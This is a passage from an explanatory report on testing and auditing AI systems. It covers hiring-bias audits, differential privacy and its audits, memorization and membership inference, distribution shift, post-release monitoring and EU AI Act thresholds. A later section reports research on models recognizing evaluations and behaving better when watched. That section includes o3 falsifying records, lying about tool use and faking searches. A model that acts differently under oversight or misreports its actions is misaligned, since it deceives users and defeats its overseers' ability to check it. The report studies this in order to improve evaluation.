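Enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement system for July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a program rejected them.

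### Can a fair rate hide an unfair decision?

Critics object that group measures don't show whether individuals are treated fairly. A lender could achieve perfect demographic parity, a ratio of 1.0, by approving the most creditworthy men and the same share of women, chosen at random. It would then refuse many women who were better risks than men it approved. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* makes the same objection to group measures in general.

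The US Supreme Court took this objection seriously in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In that case, 54 percent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The Court held that the state could not use these final figures as a defense against claims by the Black employees who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals.

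One reply is to give each person their own guarantee. *FairProof* (2024) does this with the cryptographic methods that can prove which model produced an answer. The lender commits to its network, and each applicant receives a distance and a proof that it is correct. Every applicant within that distance gets the same decision, whatever their sex or race. For the loan program's applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 30, the distance is about 4.5, because the nearest refused application is that far away.

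This would be hard for a chatbot, because there is no agreed measure of how similar two life stories are. The test can also miss discrimination through other inputs. A network that ignores race but penalizes people from certain postcodes can pass, because people from different postcodes don't count as similar.

Defenders of group rates can also point out that some harms are visible only in the aggregate. At the men's selection rate, the company with 100 female applicants would have chosen 40 women instead of 30. If bias caused the gap, about ten women lost a job because of it. Each of the 70 rejected women could have been turned down for ordinary reasons, and no statistic can identify the ten. But without the comparison of rates, the 70 would have had little reason to ask for a second look at their applications.

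## What can be proved about privacy leakage, and what must be audited?

A trained model can reveal information about its training data. A chatbot may reproduce a phone number from a web page, and a credit model may behave slightly differently toward a borrower whose record was in its training data. Proofs and measurements of privacy leakage can both be about the same number, which is usually not true for bias. That number, ε (epsilon), measures how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an experiment gives a lower limit.

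### What differential privacy promises

Suppose the lender wants to publish how many of its borrowers defaulted last year. The count is 412 with a borrower named Maria and 411 without her. Anyone who already knows about the other 411 could work out from the exact count that Maria defaulted. The lender therefore adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to the count before publishing it. Each step further from zero makes a number less likely to be drawn by a factor of e^ε. Maria's record changes the true count by one, so any published figure is at most e^ε times as likely with her record as without it.

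That short argument proves that the published count is differentially private. The general definition is

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

where M is a procedure that uses randomness, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, and A is any set of possible results. The term δ (delta) allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. A procedure that published Maria's full record with probability δ could still satisfy the formula, so δ has to be tiny.

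The definition limits every attacker, including one who knows all the other records. Let A be the set of results that lead the attacker to conclude that Maria's record was in the data. The formula then becomes

(share of members identified) ≤ e^ε × (share of non-members wrongly flagged) + δ

A member here is a record that was in the training data. The table shows what different values of ε allow, ignoring δ.

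| ε | e^ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to | Members identified if 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | At most 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | At most 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | At most 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | At most 99.97% |

An ε of 8 therefore promises very little by itself, although it is a common choice in research on private training.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that make the definition useful. First, further calculations on the result can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data again. Second, the privacy losses from several releases add up in a known way, so two counts with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of at most 2.

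### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. Training then averages the gradients and uses the average to adjust the weights. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so detectably affect the model.

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits that mark. Martín Abadi and colleagues published the standard version in 2016:

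1. Choose a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shorten it if its length exceeds a limit C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the shortened gradients, then add normally distributed noise to every number in the total. The standard deviation of the noise is a fixed multiple of C.
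4. Use the noisy total to adjust the weights, and repeat from the beginning.
5. Calculate the total ε for all the steps with a program called a privacy accountant.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes settings that show how the noise hides an example. Training takes 2,500 steps, each example has an 8.19 percent chance of joining a batch, and C is 1, so one example contributes about 205 units in the direction of its own gradient over the whole run. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 2.62 per step, which grows to only 131 over 2,500 steps because much of the noise cancels out.

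The example thus shifts the total by only 1.56 standard deviations. An attacker who saw every noisy update and wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members would identify about 22 percent of members. Someone who sees only the finished model can't do better, since the model is computed from those updates.

The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn. Larger batches help, because the noise stays the same while the useful signal grows.

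### Turning an attack into a lower limit on ε

An auditor can check the proved limit by attacking the model and turning the inequality around:

ε ≥ ln((share of members identified − δ) / (share of non-members wrongly flagged))

Suppose an auditor trains a small model 2,000 times and includes a chosen record in half of the runs. After each run, the auditor guesses from the model whether the record was included. The guess is "yes" in 330 of the 1,000 runs with the record and in 36 of the 1,000 without it. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of "yes" guesses is at least 30 percent with the record and at most 5 percent without it. If δ is negligible, these bounds imply that ε is at least ln(0.30/0.05) = ln 6, or about 1.79.

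If the proved limit is 8, the true ε is between 1.79 and 8. The gap may be there because the attack was weak, the proof was too cautious, or the auditor had too little data. Even a perfect attack, with 1,000 correct guesses of each kind, would show only that ε is at least 5.6, so this audit could not detect a program that claimed an ε of 8 but exceeded it. Detecting one would take about 11,000 runs of each kind, even with perfect guesses.

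Training a large model thousands of times for an audit is impractical, but in 2023 Thomas Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a model with a single training run. The auditor creates thousands of artificial records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, and the accuracy of those guesses gives a lower limit on the privacy leakage.

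Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues improved the 2023 method's statistics in 2025, and Agrawal and colleagues improved them further in 2026 by using each canary's numerical score instead of a yes-or-no guess. In tests on an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, using 5,000 canaries and access to every noisy update, the 2023 method gave a lower limit of 3.3, the 2025 method 4.7 and the 2026 method 6.7. So most of the gap between the 2023 method's limit and the proved ε was due to the audit rather than the proof.

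Agrawal and colleagues' higher figure depends on the scores following normal distributions. That assumption is safer here than in RoMA, the method for estimating rare failures of image classifiers, because training adds normally distributed noise. The scores also closely matched simulations, except in the extreme tails, which contained few scores.

### When the code doesn't match the proof

A proof about DP-SGD covers the algorithm, and a programmer can easily get the algorithm wrong. Agrawal and colleagues planted three mistakes in a program that claimed an ε of 8:

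| Implementation | True ε | Steinke's lower limit | Mahloujifar's lower limit | Agrawal's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise suited to half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps with the same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled twice as often as the accountant assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes a mistake only if its lower limit is above 8. The 2023 method missed all three mistakes, the 2025 method caught two, and the 2026 method caught all three. A program that passes an audit may therefore still leak far more than its developer claims.

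*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) examined an open-source program with a stated ε of 0.21, which seemed to beat earlier methods by a factor of 30. The audit showed with 99.9999999 percent confidence that the program did not meet its stated privacy guarantee.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) explains one such mistake, dividing each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of after. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the clipping limit is 1, and one example's gradient has length 50. The correct program shortens that gradient to 1 and then divides by 100, so the example moves the average by 0.01. The faulty program divides first and gets 0.5, which is under the limit and is not clipped. The example then has 50 times the influence that the noise was meant to hide.

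Cebere and colleagues look for such mistakes without any attack. Their tool runs a program on a dataset and records the input and output of each step that adds noise. It then removes or changes one person's record and reruns the program, replaying the same noisy outputs. If the input to a noise step changes by more than the program's declared limit, the two datasets are a counterexample to the claim. The check involves no sampling for errors of this type.

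The researchers examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One program cleaned its data to remove extreme values, then computed its result from the uncleaned data. Another could set the noise to zero. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

Code can work as its developers intended and still not meet the proof's assumptions. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that every batch is a fresh random sample. Many developers instead shuffle the data once and work through it in order, because that is faster, but report the ε for random sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that this overstated the privacy of models by up to four times, or up to ten times with some variations of shuffling.

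### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. As of December 2026, it appears to still be the largest openly released model of its kind. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The privacy guarantee is an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. The developers changed how they loaded the data so that the sampling would match what the proof assumes.

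The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) rate VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

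Google has since worked on private fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model to its own sensitive data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for this and for auditing the results. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, but the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorized somebody's address, private fine-tuning wouldn't remove it.

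### A guarantee for a sequence, not a person

The "one record" in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If a person's phone number appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence, but if the number appears on 200 web pages, the model may well have learned it.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears more than once. If it appears in k sequences, the limit on ε is k times as large. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, which raises the limit from 2 to 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, that limit is useless in practice. Long documents have the same problem because Google split them into several sequences.

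Google couldn't easily have protected people instead, because nobody knows which web pages concern the same person. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting each user would be better when the data can be matched to them. The lender could do this because it knows which records are Maria's. But if it treated each monthly payment as a separate record, a small ε would protect one payment, not her whole history.

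A buyer of differentially private software therefore needs to know ε, δ and the unit of protection. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises nobody can be re-identified. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to check such promises.

Tests of VaultGemma show why the unit matters. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. It found no memorized passages, even when it allowed small differences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't contradict the proof,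 because the proven guarantee applies to each copy separately. However, the researchers couldn't check Google's training data, and they didn't measure how often the model could complete similar passages it had never trained on.

### How much text ordinary models memorize

For ordinary models, which have no proved upper limit on ε, researchers can only measure how much training data they leak. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reproduced the next 50 tokens in 1.28 percent of attempts (interval 0.67 to 1.98 percent).

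Models are much more likely to reproduce passages that are repeated in their training data. Another open model, Comma, reproduced the next 50 tokens 0.9 percent of the time for passages that occurred once in its training data, and 48.5 percent of the time for those that occurred ten or more times. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 26 passages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of training sequences.

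An average can also hide extreme cases. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports obtaining two whole copyrighted books almost word for word from one commercial model, but it tested only fourteen books, too few to establish a general rate.

A model can reproduce a passage it hasn't memorized, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84 percent of similar passages that weren't in it. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore probably just prediction.

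One proposed test compares each passage with matched text that the model can't have trained on, such as newer articles from the same source. With 999 comparison passages and an allowed false-positive rate of 1 percent, a passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than the tenth most probable comparison passage. The 1 percent limit is guaranteed only if the comparison text really is similar. A passage that falls short may still be memorized, since another prompt might get the model to reproduce it.

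For 50-token passages from books, the probability cutoff for memorization in Llama 3.1 70B was as low as 10^−27, so a passage can count as memorized even if nobody would ever see the model write it. Cooper and colleagues suggest reserving "extractable" for memorized passages that a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce.

### The dispute over membership tests

A membership test predicts whether a particular document was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. Researchers usually summarize its accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that the test scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

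Early results looked impressive because many of the experiments were flawed. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that beat the best published attack on that benchmark without ever consulting the language model. The program had only learned to tell old articles from new ones, yet it identified 94.7 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members.

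Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking a model partway through training and comparing the text it had already processed with the text that came next in the same shuffled data. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six attacks they tried did significantly better than guessing.

Those attacks use fairly little compute, though. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to learn how scores differ when a document is included in the training data or left out. Their attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in normal training conditions and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about 1 billion parameters. The documents it identified most easily weren't especially likely to be ones the model would reproduce, so a low score on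 a test for one kind of leak doesn't rule out the other.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the cleanest experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, flipped a coin to choose one from each pair, and repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B with the chosen documents included. They compared the result with the original model, which had trained on neither document in any pair. For documents included once, the AUC was 0.767 in the best case, but the basic test identified only 3.8 percent of the included documents at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Setting a separate cutoff for each type of document raised this to 16.5 percent.

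A detection rate of 3.8 percent is too low to support an accusation about a single document. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about 4 of those and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. Detection improved greatly when documents were repeated in the training data, and the test began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight copies.

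It is much easier to show that a developer trained on a collection. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, but they also needed a comparison model very close to the original. Another official run, trained on the same data in a different order, worked nearly as well. Outsiders have nothing similar for most commercial models.

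Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue, according to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), that a membership test can't prove that a developer used a particular document. Such proof requires knowing the test's false-positive rate, and measuring that rate requires documents that resemble the disputed one in every relevant way but weren't in the training data. Banaei and colleagues could create these documents by random assignment before training, but a novelist who suspects that a company used her book has no equivalent novel that was left out of the data.

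A publisher could prepare for this by writing pairs of similar articles, flipping a coin to decide which article in each pair to put online, and keeping the other private. If a later model consistently gave higher probabilities to the published articles, the coin flips would rule out differences in topic or style as the explanation. The publisher could then calculate how often chance alone would produce such a result.

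## Do measured rates still hold once the system is in use?

A publisher can make two sets of articles comparable by assigning them at random, but nobody can do this for the people in a test and the people who will use the system next year. The lender's program failed on 12 of 1,000 applications from last year, which put the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at 1.94 percent. That bound allows for sampling error but not for any difference between those applicants and next year's.

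Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants were self-employed, and the program failed on 8 of them and on 4 of the other 800. The failure rates are 4 percent and 0.5 percent. The lender then advertises to self-employed people, who come to make up half of its applicants. The expected failure rate is now

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 2.25%

The program is the same, but its failure rate is now above the old upper bound. Testing a million of last year's applications would have given a much narrower interval around 1.2 percent, but that interval still would not have contained the failure rate for the new applicants.

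Statisticians call this distribution shift. If the lender knows the new mix of applicants, it can recalculate the rate as above, but only if the rate within each group stays the same, and a recession could change those rates. The lender also has little data on the group that now matters most, since 8 failures in 200 give an interval from 1.7 to 7.7 percent. It can't calculate a rate for any kind of applicant missing from its sample.

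If new kinds of cases replace 30 percent of the old ones and the rest stay the same, the failure rate provably can't rise by more than 30 percentage points. For the lender, that means a limit of 31.2 percent, which is too high to be useful.

A chatbot's measured rates can change with how users phrase their messages. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. A test made up entirely of questions could therefore give a badly wrong rate for a model whose users mostly make statements.

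### The same model in a different set-up

A model's set-up is the software around it, including its instructions, its tools and the program that passes messages to and from it. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a system's behavior as the joint result of the model, its set-up and the context, so testing the model alone isn't enough to support a safety claim about the product.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about how to vote and finds that 10 percent of the answers are wrong. The tester used the interface for software developers, but most voters use the website, where the chatbot may have different instructions and extra safeguards, so the error rate there could be higher or lower. Asking more questions through the developer interface would make the estimate for that interface more precise, but finding the error rate for voters who use the website requires testing the website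 itself.

Even an error rate from the website can go out of date. If the company later gives the chatbot a search tool, the old rate applies only to the version without it.

### What an update can change

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, uses real ChatGPT conversations to compare how often four successive models produced hateful content. An automated grader found 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. A rate measured on one version could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three for the next.

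Some of that movement may come from the users, who also changed over those months. For the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI edited the models' standing instructions during that time, which may account for some of the variation within a release. A customer can't assume that a test from March still applies in June, even if the model name is the same.

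### When a model can tell a test from real use

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't imply consciousness. Vishwarupe and colleagues study only behavior. They compare a model's responses to the same task in a test-like context and in one that resembles real use, and call the difference the Evaluation Differential.

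They also prove that testers can't detect this difference from an average score. If half of the contexts are test-like and half are ordinary, a model that behaves well in every test-like context and badly in every ordinary one scores 50 percent. A model that behaves well half the time in both kinds of context gets the same score, however many trials the tester runs.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability directly by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best. But the scores depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model tended to classify conversations written by Claude as real use, so a different mix of authors could change the ranking.

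A model that can identify tests when asked may not otherwise mention that it might be in one. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test much less often, in 26.8 percent of trials designed to detect scheming (the covert pursuit of other goals) and 0.018 percent of real conversations.

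Written reasoning may not show everything, so Anthropic also looked at internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16 percent of trials in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Researchers often look for such signs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly responded to the rigid format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts, so these signals may show only that a question looks like an exam question.

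A model can learn to recognize tests without being trained to do so. Bronson Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a stage of training meant to make OpenAI's o3 model more capable. The training itself included no alignment tests, but over that stage the share of separate alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

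### How much does recognition distort results?

The best evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior comes from experiments that alter this recognition but not the task. OpenAI and Apollo Research saw more covert behavior when they suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less when they added such reasoning. Anthropic tried a similar experiment on a Claude model's internal activity. The model's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, says that inhibiting one representation of being tested led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", while random changes had much smaller effects. According to Bharadwaj's summary, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

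Other results are less worrying. In an experiment on eight open models, researchers inserted remarks about being tested partway through the models' reasoning, and the answers hardly changed. When the models made such remarks on their own, their answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points from those without them. One small model, Qwen3-32B, accounted for most of the effect on safety. But these models already gave few unsafe answers, so recognizing a test could not have made them much safer.

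The disagreement may partly be about what to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six kinds of measurement on open models and found that the results were barely correlated, so a model can score high on one and low on another.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves in trials that it recognizes as tests, and let a be the share of trials it recognizes. Then

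rate in unrecognized trials = measured rate / (1 − a)

If a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, a measured rate of 1 percent understates its rate in the trials it doesn't recognize. That rate is 1.3 percent if the model recognizes a quarter of the trials, and 50 percent if it recognizes 98 percent of them. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test in close to a quarter of the scheming trials, but when asked, it could identify a test close to 98 percent of the time. Nobody knows which figure is nearer to the share of trials in which recognition affects behavior. The assumption that recognition stops all misbehavior is also extreme. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's rate of misaligned actions stayed high in many tests even as it reasoned more about graders and oversight.

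The question also remains open when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention oversight. In one test that gave o3 a reason to falsify records, later training cut the share of trials with reasoning about oversight from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and the share with misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may still reason about oversight without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which.

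A model that recognizes it is being tested may give fewer harmful replies than it would in use. A low rate of harmful replies in a test is therefore weaker evidence that the rate will be low in use, though even one harmful reply still proves that the model can give one.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Testers can avoid most of the clues that a model is being tested by building the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for each kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is public, the team runs the same grader on real replies and compares the result with the forecast.

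The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The analyses of earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though it had improved the method after the release. These are the results for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

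| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

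The forecast that lies about tools would triple is impressive. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

Forecasts for earlier releases were also mixed. For GPT-5.1, the method correctly predicted that hateful content would increase. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that sexual content would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two thirds. Over all 60 forecasts for the three later models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, and a method that only got the common and rare ones in the right order would also score well.

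OpenAI's usual alternative to replaying conversations is to test with prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the prompts did so in 7. The replayed conversations also gave the better estimate of GPT-5.4's rate in 6 of 9 categories.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as replaying conversations, which was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. Replaying was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody can identify those categories in advance, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them. Still, developers worry most about rates that jump, which a forecast of no change can never predict.

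GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. So the method seems to solve much of the problem of models recognizing tests, at least for GPT-5.2.

### Why tools make replay difficult

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4's past conversations through the same model. The rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

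Tools are especially hard to reproduce in a test. A model that works on software may run hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge, also a language model, compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge was wrong only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing. This is encouraging,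 but OpenAI had the complete code for these sessions, which it won't have for most customers.

The forecasts also leave out business customers, developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. A sample of one million conversations probably won't include a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but the replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 64 percent of the time.

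### Sampling after release

After release, a developer can sample from the cases the system actually handles. Suppose the lender checks 1,000 randomly chosen applications every month. At the old failure rate of 1.2 percent, it expects 12 failures, and it investigates if it finds 20 or more. If the rate hasn't changed, there will be a false alarm in about 2 percent of months, or about once every four years. If the rate doubles, the lender has about an 80 percent chance of noticing in the first month. If it rises only to 1.5 percent, that chance is about one in eight.

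This assumes that the lender can recognize a failure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of correct answers to check outputs against among the main obstacles. These answers often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. A lender learns about a default months or years after the decision, and nobody marks a chatbot's answers unless the developer pays for it.

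The share of complaints in pop-up surveys is a poor estimate of a system's failure rate. One workshop participant pointed out that most people ignore these surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

Many organizations never recorded a baseline, so they have nothing to compare new results with. Records may be scattered across several companies' computers, and a firm that rents a model often can't see when or how it changed. Reading users' conversations can invade their privacy. Human reviewers are expensive and can't keep up with a fast-growing product, while automated graders make errors of their own. Companies also have little incentive to publish the incidents they find.

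NIST leaves open how often to monitor and how to divide the work between people and machines. Judging by the lender's numbers, the answer seems to depend on the size of the change the lender needs to catch. To reliably notice a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 percent within a month, it would have to check many more than 1,000 applications.

### Conformal prediction and drift

Conformal prediction, which one tool in the verifier competition used as a fallback, uses past errors to give a guarantee about the next case. Suppose the lender predicts how much each borrower will repay in the first year and has compared 99 predictions with the results. It ranks the 99 errors by size, and the 90th smallest is $400. For the next borrower, it reports its prediction plus or minus $400. The amount repaid has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within that range.

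The proof needs one assumption, that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. This means that all possible orders of the 100 cases are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. (Ties can only help.) For n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the lender uses the error ranked

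(n + 1) × (1 − α)

rounded up to a whole number. The prediction can come from a formula or from a huge neural network, and the errors don't have to follow a normal curve.

But the 90 percent is an average over all borrowers. The range might contain the true amount for 95 percent of employees and only 70 percent of self-employed people, which averages 90 percent if one borrower in five is self-employed. If the self-employed share rises to half, the average falls to 82.5 percent. The guarantee no longer applies because the new borrowers aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

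In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version that adjusts for drift by widening the range after each miss and narrowing it after each success. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen level however the data change. But each adjustment depends on knowing whether the prediction was right, and the lender doesn't learn that for a year.

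## How do laws and companies turn a measured rate into pass or fail?

A lender that samples its program's decisions every month must also decide what failure rate is too high. The lender in these examples set its own limit at 2 percent. A real lender would set its limit in much the same way under the European Union's AI Act.

The EU's AI Act classes software used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems for hiring, policing and medical care. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". (A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.) The provider must set the threshold before the test, so it can't choose one to fit the results. But the article contains no figures. It requires only that the remaining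 risk "is judged to be acceptable", and doesn't say who decides this.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* also leaves the pass mark open. It requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. According to the European Union's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. One lender could declare a failure rate of 2 percent and a competitor 5 percent, and both could argue that their figure is appropriate.

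Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a loan program also judges whether it has met the requirements. The Act reserves outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A national authority can investigate later and dispute the provider's threshold, but it has no official number to compare it with, unlike US employment regulators, who have the four-fifths rule.

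### Standards without numbers

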